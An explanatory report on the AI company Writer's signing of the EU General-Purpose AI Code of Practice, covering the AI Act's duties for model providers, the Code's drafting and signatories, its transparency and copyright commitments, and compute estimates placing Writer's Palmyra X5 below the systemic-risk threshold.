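# Writer's signing of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

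## Writer, the AI Act and the making of the Code, up to July 2025

On 1 August 2025, Writer, a San Francisco company that sells AI agents to businesses, announced that it had signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with part of the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. That part of the law began to apply on 2 August. Rowan Reynolds, the company's general counsel, wrote the announcement, *WRITER signs on to the EU’s Code of Practice* (2025).

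### What Writer sells

May Habib, the chief executive, and Waseem AlShikh, the chief technology officer, founded Writer in 2020. Its main product is a platform on which a company's staff can build, run and supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps and operate other software to do so. In an April 2025 press release, Writer (2025) said it had hundreds of enterprise customers, including Accenture, Marriott, Uber and Vanguard. Three days before the announcement about the Code, it launched Action Agent, which combines research with the use of outside tools, according to SiliconANGLE's *Writer releases autonomous AI ‘super agent’ for enterprise users* (2025).

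Writer built its own family of large language models, called Palmyra, rather than paying for access to another company's models to run its agents. The flagship at the time of signing was Palmyra X5, released in April 2025, which can take in about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Writer said training it cost $1 million in GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Customers can use X5 on Writer's platform or through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several companies. Because other firms can build products on Palmyra, Writer is a supplier of models as well as a seller of finished software, and rules for model makers therefore apply to it.

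The description needs qualifying today. SiliconANGLE's *Writer launches major agentic AI improvements with Palmyra X6 flagship model* (2026) reported that Writer built Palmyra X6, released in August 2026, by further training GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, rather than starting from scratch. Writer's platform now also lets customers choose models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the company's announcement of X6.

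### AI systems and general-purpose AI models

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has separate rules for AI systems and AI models. An AI system is the working product, which infers an output such as a prediction, a text or a decision from its input. A model is a component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface, as the European Commission explains in its Q&A on the Act.

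For systems, the rules depend largely on use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The Act bans some practices outright, such as social scoring. It sets requirements for high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, requires disclosure in cases such as chatbots, and leaves most other systems alone. This scheme fits language models poorly, because the same model can be used in a recruitment tool and in a program for drafting advertisements. The Act therefore has a chapter for general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), which can competently do a wide range of tasks and be built into other products. Legislators added it late. The Act was first proposed a year before generative AI became popular in 2022, and MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* calls the result a compromise that left much of the content to later guidance.

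According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, a model normally counts as GPAI if its training took more than 10^23 FLOPs (arithmetic operations by a computer) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That is roughly the computation needed to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a large dataset. The exceptions are large models that do only one narrow task, which don't count, and small models with an unusually wide range of abilities, which do.

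The duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Article 2 of the Act covers providers based inside or outside the EU, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission counts providing access to a model through a cloud service or a programming interface as placing it on the market.

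The Act has no separate category for AI agents. An agent will typically contain a GPAI model and also be an AI system, so both sets of rules can apply to it. In a statement on AI regulation last updated on 1 August 2025, Writer (2025) likewise classed its Palmyra models as GPAI models and its platform as a "limited risk" AI system, which brings mainly disclosure duties. It named itself the provider of both.

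Writer's duties for Palmyra X6 are less clear, because they depend on how much computation Writer used to further train GLM 5.2. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies an existing model becomes a GPAI provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, it has to document only the changes and the new training data.

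### The duties and the dates

Four duties apply to every provider of a GPAI model. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider must:

- keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, covering its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and hand this over on request to the authorities, chiefly the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI providers;
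- give downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems, enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act;
- put in place a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting rights reservations, the machine-readable statements by which copyright holders refuse data mining of their work;
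- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

The summary of training content is the only document that Article 53 requires providers to publish. Outsiders can look for it and read it, but the technical documentation may never go beyond the company and the AI Office. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market.

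Providers of open-source models need not prepare the two sets of documentation, but the copyright policy and the public summary remain compulsory. This exception probably does not help Writer much, although its help page *Understanding our generative AI models* (2026) calls Palmyra a family of open-source models. The exception requires public weights (the trained parameters of the model) and a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and the European Commission adds that there must be no monetisation. Writer's April 2025 release describes a family that includes both proprietary and open-source models, and gives a price per million tokens for X5. The company also does not appear to rely on the exception, since its August 2025 statement lists technical documentation among the things it must maintain.

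A second tier of duties covers GPAI models with systemic risks. The Act defines these as risks that are specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of such models to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

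A model belongs in this tier because of its capability, but capability is hard to measure, so the Act uses computation as a stand-in. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOPs, a hundred times the rule of thumb for being a GPAI model at all. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can contest the presumption at that point by arguing that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this tier, and it can change the threshold as technology changes.

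Writer stated in August 2025 that each of its models was below 10^25 FLOPs and that the Commission had designated none of them. A rough calculation supports the compute claim for Palmyra X5. If a GPU costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is plausible for the hardware of the time, $1 million buys about 7 × 10^23 FLOPs. That is comfortably enough for a GPAI model, but only about 7 per cent of the systemic-risk threshold. The $1 million may not cover all the computing that counts, but the true figure would have to be about fourteen times higher for the model to reach that threshold.

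The duties for GPAI models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them, including through fines, on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This later deadline covers Writer's Palmyra X5, released in April 2025, but any new model Writer placed on the EU market after 2 August 2025 had to meet the duties immediately.

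In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act that postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* notes that it left the dates for the GPAI duties and the start of enforcement unchanged. The regulation also gave the AI Office sole supervision, with exceptions for some sectors, of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying GPAI model. A Writer agent that runs on a Palmyra model that Writer developed itself seems to fit that description.

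### How the Code came about

Article 53 sets out what a provider must achieve but gives little detail on how. For example, it leaves open how much detail is "sufficiently detailed" and which technical signals count as a rights reservation. In EU product law, harmonised standards usually settle such questions, and a company that follows them is legally presumed to conform. No such standards existed for GPAI models when the duties began, so the Act lets providers rely on codes of practice until a standard appears. Signing the Code is optional, but a provider that doesn't sign must still meet the duties and show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies.

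The Act also let the Commission set common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. Those rules would have bound everyone, so companies that disliked the drafts had a reason to keep negotiating over them.

Work began in July 2024 with a public consultation, which drew almost 430 submissions according to the European Commission's *Kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place online*. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 stakeholders took part, including model providers, small businesses, academics, rights-holders and civil society groups. *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for the European Parliament by Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), gives a figure of nearly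 1,400 participants for the first round.

The experts published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. None of them satisfied the participants, and copyright was one of the disputed issues. Rights-holders wanted strict technical measures, while providers wanted to choose their own. They also disagreed about robots.txt, a file that website owners use to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid. Rights-holders said it gave them too few options but could not agree among themselves on a replacement, as Marcelin and Apraxine point out.

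The procedure also drew complaints. MediaLaws argues that the working groups had little real influence, because participants could comment on drafts but not write them, and because model providers had their own workshops with the chairs. It also argues that the tight timetable favoured large organisations with staff to spare. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* lends some support to the complaint about unequal access. It mentions dedicated workshops for providers, though it adds that the chairs planned to invite civil society organisations too. The chairs did give some thought to smaller providers, and in the second draft they tried to take account of a provider's size.

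The Act required a finished code by 2 May 2025, but none was ready. By then the Commission was promising to cut red tape and make Europe more competitive in AI, and several European industries were calling for a pause in applying the Act. In July the Commission refused to move the legal deadlines. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began.

The Code has three chapters, each with its own authors. Transparency and Copyright are for all providers of GPAI models, and Transparency includes a standard form for documenting a model. Safety and Security applies only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. Transparency covers the law's two documentation duties and Copyright covers its requirement for a copyright policy, but neither covers the public summary of training content, for which providers have to use a separate template.

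Some technology companies complained that parts of the Code went beyond the Act, while others welcomed the changes since the third draft. Civil society groups saw improvements but remained dissatisfied. On 1 August 2025, the day of Writer's announcement, the AI Office and the AI Board, in which each member state has one representative, published their assessment. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, they found the Code to be an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance with the Act. MediaLaws reports that the Commission noted one gap, the lack of key performance indicators, meaning agreed measures of how well a signatory is keeping its commitments. The Commission accepted this for the time being because implementation was only beginning and the participating companies differed so much in capacity, but it encouraged them to consider developing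 indicators later.

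## July and August 2025: who signed, who refused and what Writer said

### Writer's stated reasons

Writer's announcement of 1 August is short and mostly general. Reynolds said the company's mission is to give businesses generative AI "they can trust", and that "balanced and practical rules" are essential to that trust as long as they leave room to innovate. Reynolds called the Code an important step towards such rules. Reynolds also linked the signature to Writer's "global, unified approach to compliance", meant to let customers keep building and using AI even though governments may regulate it differently.

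Reynolds wrote that compliance "does not start and end with the Code of Practice", and Writer expected more guidance from the Commission and from national regulators. Reynolds was right to be cautious, since the Code does not cover the public summary of training content.

The announcement contains little about what the Code requires. Reynolds promised that Writer would evaluate and monitor its models to protect against unlawful bias, misuse and harm, keep customers' data secure and obey privacy law. Most of these promises fall outside the Transparency and Copyright chapters, the two that concern Writer. Reynolds did not mention copyright. Reynolds also promised transparency about the data that customers share with Writer, but not about the data Writer uses to train Palmyra.

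Reynolds also gave no commercial reason for signing, but it is reasonable to infer one. Writer sells to large companies, which often check a supplier's legal position before they buy. A customer that builds its own product on Palmyra also needs information from Writer to meet its own duties under the Act. Signing gives Writer a simple answer to these customers' questions, and Reynolds addressed the announcement to them, writing of "the data you share with us". The limited work involved may also have mattered. Writer had placed all its models below the systemic-risk threshold, so signing required much less work of it than of the developers of the most capable models. These are inferences from Writer's business, and Writer did not confirm them in either of its public statements. They are compatible with the reasons Reynolds gave, since customers' trust is worth money to a company that sells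 to businesses.

### The first 26 signatories

Writer was among the first companies to sign, as Reynolds pointed out. The European Commission set no deadline but asked companies with models already on the market to sign before 1 August, so that the AI Office would know whom to expect. The Commission published its first list of signatories on 1 August. By 4 August the list had 26 names, including Writer's, in alphabetical order and without descriptions. The table sorts them into rough groups and shows which were still listed in September 2026.

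| Group | August 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large US developers | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | All five |
| European developers | Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Mistral AI, Pleias | All six, plus Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA |
| Other suppliers to businesses | Bria AI, Cohere, IBM, ServiceNow, Writer | All five |
| Smaller or less-known organisations | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Dweve, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, Open Hippo, Re-AuditIA, Virtuo Turing | Dweve and Open Hippo, plus AI Studio Delta |

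Some of the best-known signatories had announced their decision weeks earlier. OpenAI said on 11 July, the day after the Code came out, that it intended to sign if the EU approved the text as it stood, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Rejects European Commission’s AI Code of Practice, Citing ‘Overreach’*. Mistral AI, the French developer, had said the same by 18 July. The other European signatories include Aleph Alpha, a German start-up, and Fastweb, an Italian telecoms operator that has trained a language model for Italian.

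Writer is best compared with IBM, Cohere and ServiceNow, which also build language models and sell mainly to other businesses. Cohere is the closest match because it began as a model developer and sells models and agents to large organisations. IBM and ServiceNow are much larger and older companies, and models are a small part of their business. All three signed the code, so signing did not set Writer apart from them. Not signing might have been more noticeable, because a customer comparing suppliers could have asked why Writer had not signed when Cohere and IBM had. This makes a commercial motive more plausible, but it is still an inference.

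The number of signatories is a poor measure of the Code's reach, as the last group in the table shows. The Commission let "potential future" providers sign as well as existing ones, so an organisation could sign without having a model on the market. The Code's coverage of the AI market depends much more on a few large developers, three of which had publicly criticised it by the time the list of signatories appeared.

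### Google's reservations

Google announced on 30 July, in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, that it would sign. It said that the final version was closer to Europe's economic goals than the early drafts, and that prompt and widespread use of AI could add €1.4 trillion a year, or 8 per cent, to the European economy by 2034. It remained concerned that the Act and the Code would slow the adoption of AI, possibly through departures from EU copyright law, steps that delay approvals, or requirements that expose trade secrets.

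Google had more at stake than Writer because it develops some of the most capable models and so falls under the Safety and Security chapter. But Google's complaints about copyright and trade secrets would also apply to Writer. Reynolds expressed no reservations about the Code. Writer may have had none, or may have seen no advantage in stating any in an announcement written for customers.

### Meta's refusal

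Meta announced on 18 July that it would not sign. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025), Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said this was because the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He did not identify these measures in the post. In a longer extract published by TipRanks, he also wrote that 44 large European businesses, including Airbus, Bosch and Siemens, had signed a letter earlier that month asking the Commission to "Stop the Clock".

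MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) notes that the Commission had already confirmed that signatories could opt out of individual chapters. Meta still rejected the whole Code, which suggests that its objection went beyond a single chapter.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, answered that providers that don't sign would have to show compliance by other means and might face more scrutiny, according to Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice*. The European Commission says in its Q&A that a company that has not signed must report its measures to the AI Office and is expected to explain why they are enough, for instance with a gap analysis comparing them with those in the Code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works. Kroet notes in *Some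 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* that fines for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of annual turnover, whichever is higher.

This answer only partly meets Kaplan's second objection. The Commission uses the Code as a benchmark even for companies that have rejected it, although in principle they can comply with the Act alone. If the Code does go further than the Act, a company in Meta's position may have to justify not doing something that the law does not require. The AI Office's later conduct gives some support to this concern. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, and Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, concludes that it expected them to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. This is an informed but unofficial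 reading by a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the regulator. However, the Commission presents the gap analysis only as an example, and the Code cannot create new legal duties. Without a list of the measures Kaplan had in mind, it is hard to say how much any difference between the Code and the Act matters.

Meta refused to sign the General-Purpose AI Code but did sign a separate EU code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, according to a list of signatories updated on 18 November 2026 (European Commission, 2026). The list also includes Cohere, but not Writer, Amazon, IBM, ServiceNow or xAI. The labelling code is also voluntary, so a company missing from the list is not necessarily breaking the rules on labelling.

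### xAI's partial signature

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, used the option that Meta had passed over and signed only the Safety and Security chapter. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), the company said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It called the copyright provisions a clear over-reach.

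A company that leaves out a chapter loses the benefits of signing on the subjects that chapter covers. The European Commission therefore added a note under the list of signatories, still there in September 2026, saying that xAI would have to show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets its transparency and copyright obligations. On these two subjects, xAI is in the same position as Meta, which did not sign. Signing only the safety and security chapter, as xAI did, would have been of little use to Writer, which says it has no models above the systemic-risk threshold.

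Google and xAI both objected to the Code's treatment of copyright, but Google signed the copyright chapter and xAI did not, so a company's criticism of the Code did not reliably predict whether it would sign. Political pressure from Washington does not seem to have determined what most American companies did either. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, but Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed the full Code.

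### Other absent providers

No large Chinese developer has appeared on the list. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were missing in August 2025 and still missing in September 2026. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on EU digital regulation, reported in February 2026 that the signatories included most providers of the most advanced models on the EU market, and described Meta and the Chinese developers as the notable gaps. Apple and Nvidia, which also develop language models, are not on the list either.

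Absence from the list is weaker evidence than a public refusal like Meta's. The Commission names only signatories that agree to be named, so a company could in theory sign without appearing. A developer with no model on the EU market under its own name would also have little reason to sign.

Z.ai's absence from the signatories matters most for Writer, which built Palmyra X6 on Z.ai's model GLM 5.2. Writer's signature covers its own conduct as a provider, not how Z.ai collected its training data or documented the original model. A customer that chose Writer because it signed the Code would therefore get less assurance about X6 than about X5, which Writer trained itself.

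### Changes to the list

By April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 full signatories. Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, and LINAGORA, a French open-source software company, had joined. On the list, re-inventa had replaced Re-AuditIA, possibly because the organisation had changed its name. The newsletter's February figure of 29 signatories presumably also includes xAI.

The European Commission's list had shrunk to 21 full signatories by 1 August 2026, the day before the AI Office gained its power to enforce the rules, and it had the same 21 in September. Eight small organisations were no longer listed: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. AI Studio Delta was new. Writer was on the list in August 2025, April 2026 and September 2026, so there is no sign that it has withdrawn.

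The Commission gave no reason for the removals when it published the list. Its rules on signing allow for several explanations. A signatory may withdraw at any time, and it may also have to agree to stay on the public list. The AI Office might instead have removed organisations that turned out not to provide a GPAI model. The timing, shortly before enforcement began, would fit whether the organisations withdrew or the AI Office removed them. None of the eight was a major model developer, so losing more than a quarter of the names barely changed how much of the market the Code covers.

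## What Writer's signature commits it to

In its August 2025 statement on AI regulation, Writer classed itself as a provider of GPAI models without systemic risk. It therefore has to carry out the eight measures in the Code's Transparency and Copyright chapters but has no obligations for now under the Safety and Security chapter. Some of these measures spell out duties already in the AI Act, and others, such as a complaints procedure for copyright holders, exist only in the Code.

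### Transparency

The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* requires signatories to have a model's documentation ready when they place the model on the market. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* lists the required contents. Signatories can fill in the form or record the same information in another format. The recommended lengths for the written answers add up to about 3,000 words, which is little work for a company that kept good records during training.

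Signatories must give downstream providers their share of this information without waiting for a request. The AI Office gets its share only on request, and each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. National authorities must go through the AI Office. The table shows who can see some of the main items.

| Information | AI Office, on request | Downstream providers |
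|---|---|---|
| Existing model on which the new one is based, if any | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Exact figure | Range only |
| Types of data source, such as web crawling or licensed datasets | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected the data | Yes | No |
| Amount of training data | Yes | No |
| Computation and energy used in training | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | No | Yes |

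A company that builds a product on Palmyra will therefore learn from the form that Writer used web data, but not how Writer chose the data or obtained the rights to it. If the company asks for more, Writer has 14 days, except in unusual circumstances, to supply whatever the company needs to understand the model's capabilities and limits or to meet its own duties under the Act. Writer can still protect its trade secrets. These rights belong only to companies that build Palmyra into their own AI systems, not to customers that simply use Writer's finished agents.

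Writer must also publish contact details for such requests, update the documentation when a model changes, and keep old versions until ten years after the model's release on the market. The chapter encourages signatories to publish some of the documentation, but requires them to publish only the contact details.

### Copyright

The Copyright chapter builds on an exception in a 2019 EU directive, which allows companies to copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the copyright holder has not reserved its rights. IAPP's *The EU AI Act and copyrights compliance* notes that the directive predates generative AI tools, so legislators may not have fully anticipated their effect on works published online. The chapter does not settle how far the exception reaches. According to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, following the Code does not amount to complying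 with copyright law, which remains a matter for the courts.

The first of the five measures requires Writer to set out a copyright policy in a single document, apply it to all the GPAI models it places on the EU market and make particular people responsible for it. Publishing a summary is optional.

The next measure bars a signatory's crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, from getting around paywalls or other technical barriers. It also requires them to avoid sites that European courts or public authorities have recognised as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale.

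The third measure requires signatories to respect rights reservations made through robots.txt and through other machine-readable signals that standards bodies have adopted or that copyright holders and AI companies have broadly agreed on. The European Commission promised to publish a list of agreed signals after a series of workshops and a consultation that closed in January 2026, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*. Signatories must also publish information about their crawlers and offer copyright holders automatic notice of changes.

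How much these crawling rules affect Writer depends on who collects its data. In its answers to researchers for Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, Writer said it had trained Palmyra X5 on public internet data, licensed data and synthetic data, meaning data generated by another model. The rules cover crawling that Writer does itself or has someone do on its behalf, but not ready-made datasets that another organisation collected by crawling for its own purposes. Copyright law still applies to Writer's use of those datasets.

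Under the fourth measure, Writer must take proportionate technical steps to stop its models from unlawfully reproducing protected training material, and must forbid infringing uses in its terms. This applies to Writer's own agents and to models it supplies to others. Communia (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, pointed out that the final text no longer contains a measure against "memorisation" inside the model. A model may therefore retain protected text as long as the safeguards stop it from reproducing that text unlawfully.

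Finally, Writer must name a contact for copyright holders and accept their complaints electronically. It must handle complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, but the Code sets no deadline in days, as it does for answering requests from downstream providers.

### The authors' objection

Authors' organisations considered these commitments far too weak. The European Writers' Council, a federation representing 250,000 writers and translators, called the Code an "invitation to a self-service buffet" for AI companies in *EWC'S Position on the GPAI Code of Practice and the Template* (2025). It objected that the drafters had removed a requirement to check whether datasets bought or obtained from others were legal. It also objected that the ban on pirate sites covers only commercial-scale infringement, that the Code names only robots.txt as an opt-out signal, and that AI companies need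 not confirm to authors that they have respected an opt-out. The Council welcomed the final text's firmer wording and the measure on infringing outputs, but doubted that the largest companies would comply.

The European Commission defends the Code as guidance that helps companies meet their existing duties without adding new ones. It argues that the Code gives companies a simpler and more predictable way to show compliance, with less administrative work. On this view, the Code could never have given authors much more than the Act does, and the Act requires only a policy for complying with copyright law.

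The Council's most persuasive point is about third-party datasets, which could matter for Writer because it may have relied on such data. Its point about piracy is weaker. A signatory could crawl smaller pirate sites without breaking this particular commitment, but the Code does not make those sites lawful sources. The Commission had no power to fine any GPAI provider before August 2026, whether or not it had signed, so the Council was wrong to complain that only signatories were safe from penalties in the first year.

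### Safety and Security, and the computation behind Palmyra X5

The Safety and Security chapter sets out concrete practices for meeting the Act's extra duties for models with systemic risk, including evaluation, incident reporting and security. It does not currently apply to Writer, which has no such models. A company without them can still volunteer to follow the chapter, but the European Commission then expects it to specify which models it will apply the chapter to, and Writer named none in its statement.

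Writer's answers to the Stanford researchers make it possible to check its position. Palmyra X5 has 456 billion parameters but uses only about 50 billion of them for each token, a design known as a mixture of experts. Writer trained it on 4 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, which gives:

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOPs

This is about one eighth of the 10^25 threshold. Fine-tuning on a further 80 billion tokens of text adds only about 2 per cent.

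The result depends heavily on counting only the active parameters. With all 456 billion, the same formula gives 1.1 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the total number of parameters in this formula, but they recommend the formula only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For other designs, the general method is to count the operations in each training step. X5 doesn't use most of its parameters for any given token, so 50 billion is the right figure.

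Writer's hardware figures fit less well. It reported using 512 Nvidia H100 chips for about four weeks, or roughly 340,000 chip-hours. The H100's published peak is 989 trillion operations a second, so the chips could have performed 1.2 × 10^24 operations only by running at almost full speed throughout. Real training is much less efficient. The Commission assumes 50 per cent efficiency in its worked examples, which would give about 6 × 10^23. Writer also said in the same answers that the cluster included A100s, an older and slower chip, which widens the gap.

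Writer may have trained for longer than it reported, used fewer tokens, or used lower-precision arithmetic, which the H100 can do faster. None of these would bring the final run close to the threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, which is about eight times what the reported chips could have done even at their peak.

In its answers, Writer also gave a much larger figure for the computation used to build X5: 3 × 10^25 FLOPs including experiments, or three times the threshold. But the Commission does not count all of this. Its guidelines count computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, such as pre-training and fine-tuning. They exclude evaluations, the training of auxiliary models, and experiments that help only by teaching the developers something.

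Most of the experiments Writer listed seem to fall outside the count, including tests of different architectures and data mixtures and trial runs on smaller models. Runs that Writer stopped early and its repeated rounds of alignment training count only if it carried their weights over into X5. The 3 × 10^25 figure may also be too high. Writer said it spent about $6 million on computing, which at $2 per chip-hour and 50 per cent efficiency buys only about 5 × 10^24 FLOPs.

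Writer's figure for the final run may omit some computation that does count. X5's training data included synthetic text from an internal model, and a provider must count the computation used to generate such data, including discarded samples, if the data is not public. Generating a token takes about a third of the computation needed to train on one. Even if a model as large as X5 had written all 4 trillion tokens, and Writer had discarded nine samples for every one it kept, the total would be only about 5 × 10^24 FLOPs, half the threshold. Writer's classification therefore looks correct for X5, although this check relies on Writer's own figures and covers only one of its models.

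If Writer planned a model above the threshold, its new duties could start before training finished. The Commission expects providers to estimate computation before a large training run, and they must notify it within two weeks of an estimate that reaches 10^25 floating-point operations. Writer could contest the classification, but the extra duties would apply while the Commission considered its argument. Promised safeguards would not support that argument, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none. Following the Safety and Security chapter would be Writer's simplest way of showing that it complied with the extra duties.

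Writer might also reach the threshold without a huge training run of its own, because the computation used to produce existing weights counts if a developer builds them into a new model. This could matter for models such as Palmyra X6, if Writer changed the original model enough to count as the provider.

The threshold may change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments wanted it updated because dozens of models would soon exceed it, but that the Commission had not committed to an update. The Commission's Q&A still listed the threshold as 10^25 in July 2026. Raising it would put Writer further below the level that triggers the extra duties.

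### What signing changes in law

Writer has to document its models, inform downstream providers and have a copyright policy whether or not it signs the Code, because the Act requires all three. The 14-day deadline, the published crawler information and the complaints procedure come only from the Code. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, giving the Commission misleading information or refusing it access to a model. The article does not list breaking the Code as a ground for a fine. Writer should therefore not be fined just for answering a customer a week late, but if it refused to provide essential information, it could be breaking the Act as well.

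Signing mainly changes how the AI Office supervises a company. The Office concentrates on whether signatories are following the Code. During the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026, it also treated signatories that had not yet carried out every measure as acting in good faith. Signatories are not exempt from investigation. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand access to a model's weights and source code, and a provider facing a possible fine gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings.

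Signing could reduce a fine, but not by a fixed amount. Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. In its guidelines, the Commission says it may treat commitments a company has implemented as a mitigating factor. A company that signed but did little to implement the code could therefore expect a smaller reduction.

Following the Code does not prove compliance with the AI Act. Unlike harmonised standards, the Code creates no legal presumption of compliance, so the AI Office can still conclude that a signatory has broken the Act. Writer also cites its certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The AI Office may take relevant technical standards into account, but ISO 42001 is not a harmonised European standard and creates no presumption of compliance either.

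### The public summary of training content

Writer's statement lists "summary information about the content used to train our GPAI models" among its obligations under the Code. The European Commission confirms in its Q&A on the template for these summaries that the duty comes from the Act, not the Code, so Writer would still have to publish them if it withdrew its signature. The mistake is small, because the same statement correctly lists training summaries among the Act's requirements too.

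The template requires much more public detail than either chapter of the Code. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires a provider to name large public datasets, identify its crawlers and the period in which they collected data, and disclose whether it used data from its own users. The provider must also list the top 10 per cent of internet domains by amount of content scraped, or, if it is a small or medium-sized company, the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. For synthetic data, it must name any GPAI model on the market that generated the data, or describe the model if it was internal, as Writer's was.

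The rules are looser for licensed data, and companies report the size of the dataset only as one of three broad ranges. The template does not require a list of individual works. The European Writers' Council objected that this prevents authors from enforcing their rights over particular books. The Commission replies that the Act requires only a summary and that it also has to protect trade secrets. It recommends, but does not require, that companies tell copyright holders on request whether they scraped a particular domain. An author whose book reached Writer through a licensed collection or a small website might therefore read a complete summary and still not know whether Writer had used the book.

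## August 2025 to December 2026: the evidence on Writer's compliance

Most of the documents Writer must prepare under the Code are confidential, so outsiders cannot check directly whether they exist. The closest public substitute is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual study of how much AI developers disclose, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. Some of its questions cover the same topics as the Code, and its questions about training data closely match the EU's template for public summaries, but it does not test compliance with the Code.

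### Writer's score in the Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company earns one point for each indicator on which it publicly discloses enough about its flagship model or its practices. The average score was about 41. Writer came second with 72, behind IBM with 95 and ahead of AI21 Labs with 66.

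Writer had scored 56 in 2024. Of the nine companies that the researchers assessed in both years, only Writer and IBM improved, although more than half of the indicators were new, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. Writer was one of seven companies that wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Those six scored about half as much on average, partly because a company that writes its own report can disclose information that isn't public.

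Writer was unusually open about the resources behind Palmyra X5. In its answers, published by Stanford CRFM, it reported that 82 per cent of the training text was in English, with Spanish, French, German and Arabic making up most of the rest. It named Lambda Labs and Amazon Web Services as its computing suppliers and estimated that the final training run used about 140 megawatt-hours of electricity. It put the total cost of the model at $7–8 million. The $1 million in GPUs it had announced in April 2025 probably leaves out experiments, since the final run's 340,000 chip-hours would cost about that much at $3 an hour. IBM was the only other company to disclose its training computation or its costs.

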